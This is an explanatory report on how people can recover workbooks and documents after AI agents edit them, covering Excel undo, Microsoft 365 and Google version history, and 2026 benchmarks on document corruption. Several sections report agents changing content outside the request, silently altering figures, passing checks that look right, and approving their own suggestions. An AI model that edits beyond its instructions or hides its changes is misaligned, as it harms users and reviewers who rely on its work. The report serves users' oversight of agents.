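According to Microsoft's developer documentation, Excel keeps a separate undo stack for each user, which includes the actions of any add-in that user runs. If an agent running as an add-in deletes orders from a shared workbook, the person who ran it should be able to restore them by pressing Ctrl+Z straight away, without affecting new orders added by a co-author. A co-author who notices the mistake first can't undo the deletion, because it is on the other user's stack.

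Until autumn 2025, undo was little use for reversing changes made by agents that run as add-ins, as Claude and ChatGPT do in Excel. An add-in's commands used to clear the entire undo history, so users couldn't even undo what they had typed beforehand (Wu, 2025, *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins*). Users can now undo most of these commands. By default, each undo step covers one batch of commands that the add-in sends to Excel, so undoing a long job may take many presses of Ctrl+Z. Developers can group several batches into one step, but a group times out after 20 seconds by default and 120 seconds at most, so an agent that works for five minutes can't fit all its changes into one step.

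Some commands still clear the stack. After one of these, the user can't undo the command itself or anything that came before it. Microsoft lists the exceptions, and deleting rows and changing cell values are not among them. These are some that an agent might plausibly use:

| What the add-in does | Excel on the web | Excel on Windows and Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or copies a sheet | Clears the stack | Clears the stack |
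| Protects or unprotects a sheet | Clears the stack | Clears the stack |
| Saves the workbook | Clears the stack | Clears the stack |
| Refreshes all data connections | Clears the stack | Clears the stack |
| Renames, moves or hides a sheet | User can undo it | Clears the stack |
| Changes the borders or number format of a named cell style | Clears the stack | User can undo it |

The order of the steps therefore matters. When an agent on a Windows computer renames the sheet "Sales clean" and deletes rows, the user can undo the deletion only if the renaming came first. Some careful habits also prevent undo. If an agent unprotects a sheet, edits it and protects it again, or saves the workbook when it finishes, the user can't undo its edits.

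Microsoft's list may also be incomplete. In February, the developer schoong (2026) complained in *Ability to save settings in Excel workbook without clearing Undo stack* that storing an add-in's settings in the workbook also clears the stack, although the documentation implied otherwise. This is only one report, and Microsoft may have fixed the problem since. But users can't see which commands an add-in has used, so the only reliable way to test whether they can undo its changes is to press Ctrl+Z.

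Microsoft says Undo can't reverse changes made by Office Scripts, which are small programs that automate work in Excel. It tells users to restore an earlier version from OneDrive or SharePoint instead. If an agent writes and runs such a script, the user can restore the earlier contents only through version history.

Microsoft's list covers add-ins, and it is unclear how much of it applies to Copilot, which is Microsoft's own product. Undo ends with the session, and prior versions depend on where the file is stored and how an administrator has set up the storage. Microsoft therefore goes too far when it tells users, on a help page for editing with Copilot in Excel, that they can "easily undo changes or view prior versions at any time".

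### When Microsoft 365 saves a version

Microsoft's *How versioning works in lists and libraries* explains that, with AutoSave on, each saved version captures a point in time rather than an individual edit. Microsoft's introduction to AutoSave gives the interval between versions as about ten minutes, but its advice on versioning practice gives it as "every few minutes". Petri's *Understanding SharePoint Online Versioning*, an independent account, also gives about ten minutes, but adds that the interval depends on the amount and type of editing. Pasting a large amount of text into Word or losing the connection usually triggers a new version. A long session can easily produce 20 to 30 versions.

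If the agent's edit is the first change of the session, the history already contains the state before it, which is the end of the previous session. But if the user types for nine minutes and then calls the agent, there may be no saved version that contains those nine minutes of work without the agent's changes.

According to Microsoft, the platform creates a new version during co-authoring when a different user begins working on the document, which would separate the agent's edit from the next person's work. This may not always happen. MSNewbie (2020), in *SharePoint Versioning*, a post on Microsoft's forum, described a test in which two people co-authored a document in the browser and the platform created only one version. The service has changed in the six years since, but the test is still a reason not to expect a separate saved version at every handover.

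When someone uploads a file with the same name as an existing one, SharePoint keeps the old file as an earlier version. So if an agent that works outside Excel, such as Claude Cowork, replaces a workbook with a new file in a folder that syncs with OneDrive or SharePoint, the original should be in the version history, even though Excel's undo can't restore it.

By default, anyone who can read a file in SharePoint can view its versions, and anyone who can contribute to the library can delete them. Microsoft advises against switching versioning off, but an administrator can do it with a script or a developer tool. In libraries that require people to check files out, SharePoint creates a version only when someone checks the file back in, so an afternoon's work may be saved as a single version.

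### How long Microsoft 365 keeps versions

By default, an organisation's new document libraries keep the last 500 versions of a file, with no expiry date, according to Microsoft's *Set default organization version limits for new document libraries and OneDrive accounts* as it stood in January 2025.

AutoSave can use up the 500-version limit quickly. Practical 365's *The Biggest Change to SharePoint Versioning Ever* mentions that editing the article itself created 25 versions. At 25 versions a day, a workbook edited every working day would reach the limit in about four weeks and then start losing its oldest versions. If someone checking the totals at the end of a quarter finds a mistake from the first month, the version from before the mistake might be gone.

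Administrators can choose other limits for the organisation, and site owners can override these for a site or a library, as Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive* describes. One option is to make versions expire after a set period. Microsoft counts this period from the day a version stops being the current one, so with a 60-day limit, the state from just before the agent's edit lasts for 60 days after the edit, even if the file had been untouched for months. The settings page does not allow less than 30 days or fewer than 100 versions, although an administrator can set lower limits with developer tools.

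Microsoft recommends a third option, an automatic setting that thins the history as it ages. Microsoft's planning guide gives the schedule:

- For the first 30 days, it keeps every version, up to the limit of 500.
- From 30 to 60 days, it keeps those from the top of each hour.
- From 60 to 180 days, it keeps those from the beginning of each day.
- After 180 days, it keeps those from the beginning of each week, until the file reaches 500 versions.

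In Microsoft's example, this reduces the storage used by a heavily edited file's versions by 96% within six months. Some earlier state always survives, so the automatic setting suits a quarterly workbook better than a simple limit on the number of versions. But the surviving versions get further apart over time. Suppose a colleague entered an order on a Tuesday and the agent wrongly deleted it that Thursday. Six months later, one weekly version predates the order and the next was saved after the deletion, so neither contains it.

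Libraries that distinguish drafts from published versions hold at most 511 drafts between one published version and the next. After that, current versions of Office overwrite the latest draft with each save until somebody publishes.

When SharePoint removes versions because of a limit, it deletes them permanently. It ignores version limits while a file is under a legal hold or a retention policy, which is an organisation's rule that content must be kept for a set time. Files in a legal or finance department may therefore have a much longer version history than users realise.

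### Google Docs, Sheets and other files in Drive

Google keeps version history for files in its own formats but doesn't publish a fixed number of days or versions that it keeps. Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, current in November 2026, describes grouped versions that the user can expand and says that Google may occasionally merge a file's revisions. Because of this merging, a program that requests the list of revisions may not receive every change, according to Google's developer documentation. If Google merges the version from just before an agent's edit with the one from just after it, the earlier version is no longer available separately.

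Users can stop Google from merging a version with others by naming it. A spreadsheet can have up to 15 named versions and a document up to 40. Users can also name earlier versions, so when they discover damage, it makes sense to name the last good version before doing anything else.

Only people who can edit a file can see its version history. Managers with view-only access to a sales sheet, for example, can see that a total has dropped but can't look at yesterday's version to find out why. The owner of a file in a personal Google account can permanently delete its history, except for named versions. Work and school accounts don't have this option. Google's programming interface can't delete revisions of Docs and Sheets, so an agent that works only through that interface can't erase them.

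An Excel or Word file stored in Drive has less protection. Google's *Manage file revisions* explains that Drive typically keeps an old revision of such a file for 30 days, or until the file has 100 newer revisions, if that happens sooner. Users can mark up to 200 revisions "Keep Forever", but they have to do so before Drive deletes them.

An agent that saves very often could use up the 100 revisions in minutes. A vendor's blog post, *Why Google Drive Version History Fails for Autonomous Agents*, describes an agent that writes to the file about 360 times an hour. At that rate, the version from before the run would be gone after about 17 minutes if Drive deletes revisions as soon as it is allowed to. Most document agents write the file once or a few times per request, so the 30-day limit is more likely to matter for them.

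Converting the workbook to Google Sheets, which Gemini requires anyway, creates a new file with the better kind of version history, while the Excel original keeps the weaker kind.

### The recycle bin and backups

The recycle bin holds deleted files, but not deleted rows or paragraphs, so it would help if an agent deleted the whole sales workbook. In SharePoint, it also holds versions that a user has deleted from a file's history, which would help if a co-author deleted the only good version. Microsoft says that people can recover these versions from the site's recycle bin for a limited period. Versions that the platform removes under a limit, or in a clean-up that an administrator schedules, never go to the recycle bin.

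SharePoint can also restore a whole library after many files are damaged at once. According to Practical 365, this depends on the same saved versions, so it can't bring back anything that the version limits have already removed. It is a poor way to fix one bad workbook, because it also rolls back other files in the library, which may contain good work from the same day.

The last layer is the organisation's own backup, a separate set of copies that an administrator usually controls. Its contents depend on how often it runs and how long the organisation keeps it. Its main advantage is that, because it is separate, it can still hold a file after a version expires, the history is deleted or the account is closed. But users normally have to ask for help to access it, and a nightly backup of the sales workbook would be missing anything people entered in the morning before the agent ran.

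Backups also cover things that version history doesn't. CubeBackup, which sells backup software and so has a reason to stress the gaps, points out that Google Drive has no version history for folder structures. If an agent moves 300 documents into the wrong folders, each document's version history stays intact but can't be used to return the document to its original folder.

### Can the history separate the agent's edits from the user's?

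Version history in Microsoft 365 and in Google's editors records who changed a file and when. An agent in the user's session works through the user's account, so its edits probably appear under the user's name. A colleague checking the history would see that Maria changed the workbook at 10:02, but would have to ask her whether she or an agent made the changes.

Excel's separate change history, which lists edits to cells, is more informative. According to Microsoft's *What is New in Excel for May 2026* (2026), the Show Changes pane in Excel for the web now puts a Copilot icon on each change a collaborator makes with Copilot. Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's monthly announcements, reports that Copilot gained a skill in August that can summarise how people and AI have each modified a workbook. Windows Latest (2026) also highlighted this distinction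 in its report on the update. According to the same release notes, Microsoft began grouping Copilot's edits into summary cards in November, at first only for early testers on Windows.

The August skill can also help undo specific edits or restore formulas to an earlier working state. If it works well, a colleague could use it hours later to reverse one bad edit while keeping everything that came after, which neither undo nor version history would allow. It is unproven for a case like the sales workbook. Microsoft's announcement mentions specific edits and formulas, not hundreds of deleted rows, and on its help page for the change history, Microsoft still directs users to version history to restore multiple changes. The repair would also be another Copilot edit that someone would have to check.

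The icon identifies Copilot only. Microsoft does not promise one for Claude, ChatGPT or any other add-in.

Google Sheets offers less. A user can right-click a cell to see its edit history, but Google warns that it may omit deleted rows, formatting changes and changes made by formulas. In Docs, a user can select a passage and see who edited it, but only on certain business and education plans. Google's help pages refer only to people as editors and mention no separate label for Gemini. In its post on autonomous agents, the vendor claims that Google's programming interface for revisions doesn't distinguish human edits from automated ones. The vendor has something to gain from this claim, but it fits Google's description.

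### Files without a saved history

Copilot in Excel used to work only on cloud files with AutoSave on, so nearly every workbook it could edit had a version history. Microsoft dropped that requirement in 2026, and users can no longer assume that a workbook Copilot edits has one.

Microsoft announced in a February 2026 roadmap entry, *Local file support for Agent Mode in Excel*, that the agent would work on files stored on the user's device. Chris Menard Training's *Excel Copilot Now Works on Local Files (Edit with Copilot)* demonstrates this on a workbook in the Downloads folder. Copilot corrects spellings, dates and number formats throughout the sheet from a single prompt, though in some cases it first asks whether to continue without saving.

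The user can discard Copilot's work by closing that workbook without saving. Once the user has saved and closed it, neither undo nor Microsoft 365 can restore the old content. The user would need a backup of the computer or a copy made earlier. A typical case is a workbook sent as an email attachment and opened from the Downloads folder, although the attachment in the email still holds the original.

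A cloud workbook with AutoSave off has a version history, but nothing goes into it until someone saves. Since July 2026, if such a workbook has unsaved changes, Excel shows a reminder to turn on AutoSave before Copilot starts, which the user can ignore. If they ignore it, closing without saving loses both their own unsaved work and Copilot's edits. If they turn AutoSave on, their work is saved, but Copilot's edits also go straight into the file. Saving by hand before Copilot starts and leaving AutoSave off avoids both problems, because closing without saving then discards only later changes.

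### The sales workbook at ten past three

Suppose the sales workbook is in SharePoint with AutoSave on, and the agent identifies duplicates much less accurately than before. It deletes 214 rows, all of them real orders.

| Time | Event | Rows in the workbook |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | SharePoint saves a version | 4,000 |
| 10:02 | The agent deletes 214 real orders | 3,786 |
| 15:00 | A colleague has finished adding 40 new orders | 3,826 |
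| 15:10 | Someone notices that orders are missing | 3,826 |

Ctrl+Z would probably have fixed this at 10:03. By 15:10 it works only if the person who ran the agent still has the workbook open and no later command has cleared the undo stack, and they would first have to undo everything else they have done since 10:02. Undo doesn't help the colleague if they are the one who notices.

Restoring the 10:00 version brings back the 214 missing orders but removes the colleague's 40 new ones, leaving 4,000 rows instead of the correct 4,040. Because 4,000 is a familiar row count, the loss of the new orders could easily go unnoticed. Restoring also undoes any corrections that people made to existing orders during those five hours, and these are harder to spot than missing rows.

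The lost work is still recoverable, because the restored version becomes the new current one and the 15:10 state should remain in the history. If the 40 new orders are together at the bottom and someone can confirm that nobody has changed anything else, the quickest repair is to restore the old version and paste the 40 rows back in.

It is safer to leave the current workbook in place and bring the missing orders back into it:

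1. Open the 10:00 version in its own window without pressing Restore. In Google Sheets, make a copy of the old version instead. Restoring there would also clear the cell-by-cell edit history for everything before the restore.
2. Find the orders that are in the old version but not in the current workbook. If every order has its own number, a lookup formula does this in a minute and should return 214 rows.
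3. Copy those rows into the current workbook and correct their region names, since they still have the old spellings.
4. Check that the workbook has 4,040 rows and that the comments are beside the right orders.

The second step is much harder without order numbers. The agent deleted these rows because they looked the same as others, so a formula that searches the current workbook for each old row will find the matching row that remains and won't flag the deleted one. The user has to count the matching rows in each version instead. If a customer bought the same product twice on one day, the old version has two such rows and the current one has one. Before counting, the user also has to make the region names match, because "NW" in the old version is now "North West".

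All of this can take an hour or more, though the agent made the mistake in seconds, and it repairs only the workbook. The management workbook will show the right totals when its links next refresh, but a figure copied from it into a presentation at noon will stay wrong until someone corrects it.

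## How often do agents damage the documents they edit?

In tests, agents damage documents often enough that anyone who gives an agent regular work should expect it. The best figures come from three benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems) published in 2026. On demanding edits to short text files, the strongest models of spring 2026 did serious damage within the first two edits in 7% to 14% of runs. On Word files, the best agent failed a strict check for unwanted changes in about one task in ten, and the worst failed in nearly half. None of the benchmarks tested Copilot or Gemini inside the live application, where the rates could be quite different.

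### One round trip with a ledger

To measure damage, a tester has to know what the file should look like after the edit, and working that out by hand for thousands of edits is expensive. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark released in April that avoids this step. Each task has one instruction to change a document and another to change it back. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original, so the researchers can score the result without an answer key.

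One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with it goes like this:

1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each expense category. It also receives five related documents that it doesn't need, including the chart of accounts and the reimbursement policy, because real folders contain such things.
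2. In a new session, with no record of the first, the model receives the separate files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program converts the original ledger and the rebuilt one into structured records, compares them and gives a score from 0 to 100.

If the model drops a payment while splitting the ledger, or changes $48.20 to $42.80, the score falls, because the model no longer has the original when it merges the files and can't correct the mistake. But if it puts a travel payment in the food file and leaves the entry unchanged, the merge puts the payment back where it was, and the score isn't affected. The score therefore measures how much of the content survived, and a high score is only weak evidence that the split was right.

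The program compares meaning rather than characters. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score by many points, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it at all. When the researchers report that a model degraded 25% of a document's content, they mean that the score fell by 25 points, not that a quarter of the words were wrong.

The full benchmark has 310 of these work environments in 52 professional domains, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. The documents are real ones found online, each with 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or a few pages of prose. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten round trips, or 20 edits, in each environment.

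### Losses over twenty edits

The three best models lost 25 points on average over the 20 edits. The average loss across all 19 models was 50 points. These are the results for four leading models:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure within 2 edits | Runs with a large failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
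| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 66.0 | 17.0% | 53.2% |

The two-edit scores are the better guide for someone who makes one request and then checks the file. The 20-edit scores are closer to what happens when an agent makes many different changes to a shared file over a quarter and nobody compares the result with the original. The variety of the changes matters, because four GPT models' final scores were about 20 points higher when the models repeated a single task ten times instead of rotating through several.

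Losses also depended on the kind of document. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 domains, and Python code was the only domain where most of the models did. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.2 preserved repetitive, numerical documents slightly better than ordinary prose, so a table of orders should fare better than a contract. But it did slightly worse on tasks that involved classifying items or splitting and merging files, and deciding which orders are duplicates is a kind of classification.

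Document size had a larger effect. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Users can apply this by giving the agent only the files it needs.

### Few failures, but large ones

Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a document lost at least 10 points in a single round trip. For the four models in the table, these failures caused between 81% and 86% of the total loss. In other rounds, the document often came back almost perfect. IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on* compares repeated editing to photocopying a photocopy, which gets a little more blurred each time. That comparison fits the averages but not the individual runs. The stronger models were no better at avoiding small errors, but they had fewer large failures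 and had them later.

If both edits in the first round trip are equally risky, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a large failure in about one edit in 30, and GPT-5.4 in about one in 14. These estimates are rough because the researchers can't tell which of the two edits went wrong.

This pattern makes it hard to learn from experience whether an agent is safe. An agent that badly damages one file in 14 will get through three edits without a large failure about 80% of the time. A user who checks those three edits reasonably starts to trust the agent, and may stop checking before an edit goes badly wrong. If every edit did a little damage instead, the user would find some in each of the first three and become careful.

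Version history also works quite well for this pattern. A version saved just before a large failure is nearly intact, so someone who notices the failure at once can recover almost everything by restoring that version. If the damage were gradual, no saved version would be both recent and clean. But each further day of work by co-authors makes even a large failure harder to repair, as in the sales workbook.

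Better models tend to do damage that is harder to spot. Missing content explained 70% to 73% of the loss for two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models. The rest was content that was still in the document but wrong. In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, Shanti Greene, a data scientist at a software company, recommends checking the word count of documents that an agent isn't supposed to change. This would catch a missing page but not a changed figure, such as $42.80 in place of $48.20.

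Having another model check for damage doesn't solve the problem either. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely the edited documents matched the originals. When the two documents were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's own scores. It tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked like the originals. This is a reason to doubt self-checks like the one Copilot runs in Excel, although Copilot checks its work differently.

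### What breaks in Office files

Plain text files have no live formulas, hidden sheets or heading styles, so DELEGATE-52 can't show what happens to these. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DOCOPS*, tested agents on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. Their benchmark, published in July, has 210 tasks:

- 50 are single edits.
- 40 combine several edits in one file.
- 60 are long jobs on one file.
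- 60 are long jobs across several files.

The researchers made the files themselves, based on requests in online communities and published workflows.

For each task, a program opens the finished file and checks its structure, for instance whether a cell holds a working formula and not just a number. It also checks that the required text is present and that specified parts outside the request, such as other worksheets, are still intact. A human reviewer agreed with the program's result in 122 of 128 sampled cases.

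The best system, GPT-5.5 running in Codex with written guidance for each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks. Averaged over the software setups it was tested in, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single edits but only 23.7% of the longer jobs across several files.

Excel had the steepest decline. It was the easiest format for single edits but the hardest for long jobs on one file, where the average pass rate was 5.8%, compared with 43.3% on short combinations of edits. These averages include small open models and a very limited set of tools, so the best system almost certainly did better than 5.8%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the way formulas, cell references, sheet order and hidden state depend on one another in a workbook, so that one local error can spread.

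The researchers sort the failures into three groups. Most often, the agent did not check meaning and accepted a result that looked right, such as plain numbers where the task required formulas. In other cases, the agent lost track of the document as a whole and left sheets in the wrong order or old pages in place.

The third group, destructive editing, is the most relevant to in-place edits. The agent makes the visible change but breaks part of the file's structure that it should have preserved, such as a formula, a validation rule, a heading level or a bookmark. In one PowerPoint example, a table looked corrected, but the underlying table was still wrong.

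An agent could damage the sales workbook in the same way. Suppose the region column accepts only names from a dropdown list, and the totals are formulas. The agent rebuilds the sheet with tidy region names but leaves out the dropdown list and writes the totals as fixed numbers. Every cell shows the right value at first. But when a colleague later adds an order, the total doesn't change, and if someone types "NW" again, Excel accepts it.

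Agents can also produce files that Word can't read properly. A Word document is a compressed package of XML files, which mark up content with labels. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents unpacked the document, edited the XML and repacked it instead of using Word's programming interface. The software that writes the XML may rename a label in one place while other parts of the file still use the old name. Word may then fail to open the file, or open it and discard the changes without warning.

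The researchers list this among several failures they saw and don't give a rate. A file that won't open is a serious but obvious problem, so the user will look for an earlier version straight away. If Word discards the changes without warning, the user may send out a contract believing it contains the new clause.

### Changes outside the request

Ding and colleagues also measured how often agents changed parts of a document unrelated to the request. They collected real Word documents from the web, reset the formatting of one object in each, such as a paragraph, table or picture, and asked agents to restore it. Each of the 280 edits had three versions of the instruction. One listed every change, another named an object to match, and the last left the agent to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document.

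They scored the object and the rest of the document separately. These are the averages over the three versions:

| Agent and model | Object fully correct | Rest of the document unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 90.6% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.2 | 36.0% | 90.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Kimi CLI, Kimi K2.6 | 31.5% | 85.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 62.7% |
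| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 55.7% |

An edit fails the check on the rest of the document if even one other object changes, so a stray font change counts as much as a lost paragraph. The percentages are shares of all 280 edits, so edits that produced no usable file probably count as failures too. GPT-5.4's 44% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that it ruined 44% of the documents. But the common failures included changes to the text itself and formatting that spread to unrelated objects.

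Doing the task well and leaving the rest of the document alone were fairly separate abilities. When the instruction listed every change, GPT-5.5 got the object right 55.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 45.4% of the time. But GPT-5.5 left everything else intact in only 65.4% of those documents, compared with 92.1% for Sonnet. A buyer who compared only their task success would pick the model that makes more unwanted changes.

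Nine human annotators working by hand in Word got the object fully right 42.5% of the time, less often than the best agent. Their usual mistake was overlooking a required setting. The published results don't include how often they disturbed the rest of the document, which would be the more useful comparison here.

### Do better tools prevent damage?

In DELEGATE-52's main test, the models had no tools and wrote out the modified files themselves, so they could damage any line they had to reproduce. An agent that uses Excel's own commands can rename a region without touching the other columns, so one might expect tools to prevent most of this damage.

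Laban and colleagues repeated the test with four GPT models that could read files, write files and run code. All four did worse than they had without these tools, by 6 points on average after 20 edits. GPT-5.4, the best of them, scored 68.3 with the tools and 71.5 without them. One reason is that using tools made the models read two to five times as much text, and models become less accurate as the amount of text grows. IBM, which sells agent software, accepts this explanation and quotes one of its engineers as saying that many models start to struggle at around 10,000 tokens.

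The other reason is that the models made limited use of the tools. The researchers had left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they didn't think anyone would delegate these to a language model. GPT-5.4 made edits by running code 45% of the time and by writing out files 49% of the time, so it often used the method that the tools were supposed to replace. Many spreadsheet users do ask agents to sort and clean data, and the result is probably too pessimistic for that work.

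The researchers also describe their tool setup as basic, and Jiang and colleagues found that the setup greatly affects results. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of their tasks when it could use only a fixed set of document commands, 52.4% when it had a command line, and 64.8% in Codex without the written guidance. The guidance added only about two points. So a model's results with one set of tools are a poor guide to its results with another. Copilot and Gemini have tools that Microsoft and Google built for their own applications, and these could work better or worse than the tools tested.

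### Failed tasks and damaged files

The best agent passes 67.1% of tasks, and the share of files it damages is lower than its 32.9% failure rate. Jiang and colleagues count a task as failed if the agent runs out of time or produces no file, and neither of these harms the original. An agent can also fail by leaving out part of the work while preserving everything that was there. The published figures don't allow an exact damage rate to be calculated.

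SpreadsheetBench, the benchmark that Microsoft and Google cite, has the opposite problem. Its tasks come from questions that real users posted in online forums, so they are more realistic than those in many tests. But according to Jiang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, it doesn't explicitly check whether the rest of the file is preserved. An agent that puts the right answer in the right cells but overwrites a column of comments next to them might still pass.

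Gemini's reported score of 70.48% on SpreadsheetBench is good evidence that it can often do what a user asks in a spreadsheet, but little evidence about what else it changes. The score can't be compared with the 67.1% for GPT-5.5, because the tasks and the checks are different.

All three benchmarks also leave out mistakes caused by ambiguous requests, like the deleted orders in the sales workbook. DELEGATE-52 uses only precisely worded edits, and it excludes deletions because no instruction can bring back deleted content. Jiang and colleagues revised ambiguous tasks before using them. Ding and colleagues required agents to work out what the user wanted, but kept only cases where the document contained the answer. In ordinary use, misunderstandings add to the errors that these tests measure.

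### From the tests to the live application

Laban described DELEGATE-52 to IT Brew as a stress test and said that its results "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction." That is a fair warning, because most people don't ask an agent to split a ledger into a dozen files and merge them again, and someone watching Copilot work in an open document can stop it or correct it. A small change made through the application's own commands, such as fixing the spelling of one region's name, probably puts the rest of the file at much less risk than these tests did.

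The tests may understate the damage agents do on bigger jobs. Their documents are short, and a workbook with 4,000 orders is far larger than anything in DELEGATE-52. An agent might not have to read or rewrite the whole workbook, but it would have many more rows to get wrong. Real users also revise their requests as they go, which the researchers expect to make the losses worse. DocOps does not cover files that several people edit at once, so it doesn't measure how well an agent handles rows that a co-author adds while it is working.

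Newer models will probably do less damage. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 71.5, compared with 14.7 for a version of GPT-4o from 16 months earlier. But progress from one model to the next can be small. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 in its best setup passed 67.1% of the tasks, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.4. The gain was larger for leaving the rest of a Word document alone, where GPT-5.5 scored 62.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 55.7%, but both were far behind Claude Opus 4.6.

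Ding and colleagues also protected the original files by telling every agent to copy the document first and edit only the copy. When an agent produced a file that Word couldn't open, the researchers scored it zero and still had the original.

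## Do tracked changes and suggestions help people catch bad edits?

Tracked changes and suggestions help people find an agent's edits and reverse them one at a time, but people still accept many of the bad ones. In the closest experiment, from *Beyond the Chat* (2023), people accepted about three quarters of a writing tool's inaccurate edits, even though each edit was marked in the text and applied only after a click. No published study seems to have compared how many bad agent edits people catch with and without tracking, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

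### How Word stores a tracked change

When someone deletes a word with Track Changes on, Microsoft Word keeps it in the file, inside a label that marks it as deleted. Microsoft's *DeletedRun Class*, a developer page that quotes the international standard for Word files, gives the example of a deletion by Joe Smith on 31 March 2006. The label holds an identifying number, his name and the time. An inserted word gets a similar label. Accepting a deletion removes the word and its label, while rejecting it removes only the label, so the word becomes ordinary text again.

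The name and date are optional, according to docx4java, a developers' site that reproduces the standard. An agent that writes these labels itself could leave out the name or enter the user's.

Suppose a contract contains the sentence "The Customer shall pay each undisputed invoice within 30 days of receipt." A user asks an agent to change the period to 45 days. The agent does so but also drops the word "undisputed", so the customer would have to pay invoices that it is contesting. Word could show the edit in either of these ways:

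- **Word by word:** The Customer shall pay each ~~undisputed~~ invoice within ~~30~~ **45** days of receipt.
- **Whole sentence:** ~~The Customer shall pay each undisputed invoice within 30 days of receipt.~~ **The Customer shall pay each invoice within 45 days of receipt.**

With word-by-word marking, a lawyer can see at once that the agent deleted a word nobody asked it to remove, and can reject that deletion while accepting the new period. When the agent replaces the whole sentence, all 23 words are marked, and the lawyer has to compare the two sentences to find the difference. If they find it, they have to put "undisputed" back by hand. In a 200-word paragraph, a missing "not" would be very easy to overlook.

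Which version the lawyer gets depends on how the agent makes the edit. If the agent gives Word a whole new paragraph, the tracked changes will usually show the entire old paragraph deleted and the new one inserted. InkSync, the tool tested in *Beyond the Chat*, instead compares the old and new text word by word and marks only the differences. Its designers also instructed the model not to propose single edits that rewrite a whole paragraph. Microsoft advertised word-level tracking for Copilot in April 2026, but Hendrich's sample prompt still tells Copilot not to rewrite whole sentences unless necessary.

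Marking edits in smaller pieces doesn't always make them clearer. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of ways to describe edits, contrasts matching strings of text, which highlights surface changes, with matching passages by meaning. If an agent has rewritten a sentence, word-by-word marking can leave fragments scattered around shared words such as "the" and "of", and the old sentence followed by the new one is easier to read.

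### Suggestions in Google Docs

Google Docs also keeps the old and new text together in the document. According to *使用註解和建議*, the Chinese edition of a Google developer guide, a suggested insertion is text with a suggestion number attached. A suggested format change is a note on existing text that lists the properties to change, such as bold. A program can request the document with the suggestions in place, all accepted, or all rejected.

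The position of text in a document depends on whether the view includes suggestions. In one of Google's examples, a 19-character suggestion moves the start of the next paragraph from position 32 to position 51. An agent that reads the document without suggestions and then edits by position could put its text in the wrong place.

Outside developers have only recently been able to make their agents use suggestions. Google (2026) made the feature available to programs in general on 30 September, after a preview that began in July, and added it on 1 October to a preview service built for AI agents. Programs with permission to edit a document can also accept suggestions, so an agent with that permission can approve its own. The review step therefore protects users only if the agent leaves the decision to them.

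Suggestion mode can also fail. Google warns that a text change may go through even though the matching suggestion isn't saved, and tells developers to check for this. StackOne's *Google Docs connector* (2026), the change log of a product that links agents to Docs, reports that until a fix on 12 November, the connector dropped the setting that asks for suggestions, so edits went straight into the document. A user who expected suggestions would have seen no marks and might have thought the agent hadn't changed anything.

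### Why spreadsheets have no close equivalent

It is harder to keep both the old and new versions of a cell than of a sentence, because every formula that reads the cell needs one current value. Suppose an agent proposes raising a growth rate from 3% to 5%, and 4,000 formulas depend on that cell. If the workbook keeps calculating with 3%, the reviewer can't see what the change would do, but if it calculates with 5%, the change has already taken effect. Excel could calculate both results, but it would then have to maintain two versions of the workbook.

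Deleted rows cause the same problem in the sales workbook. While the 120 deletions are pending, the quarterly total used by the management workbook has to either include those orders or leave them out.

One edit can also change far more cells than anyone could review. MrExcel's *Excel 2024* (2024) describes typing a new value into cell B5, which makes formulas in many other cells recalculate. Excel logs this as a single change to B5. This is a sensible record of the cause, but it doesn't show which totals changed or by how much.

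### Highlighted cells and change logs

Highlighting shows which cells an agent changed, but it doesn't explain the new values. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested an Excel agent with eight people. The agent paused after each step and highlighted every affected cell, but the participants found this insufficient. Four of them said that they still couldn't see the logic behind the values, and that clicking through a large range to read each formula was impractical.

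The researchers propose showing users the operation that caused a change. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user should see the formula once, with an explanation, instead of 500 highlights. This would work well for the sales workbook, where a user could scroll through 120 flagged rows without noticing anything wrong. The rule "delete any order with the same customer, product and date as an earlier one" makes the problem with repeat orders fairly obvious. However, only six of the 16 people in their later experiment used the feature that displayed the formulas.

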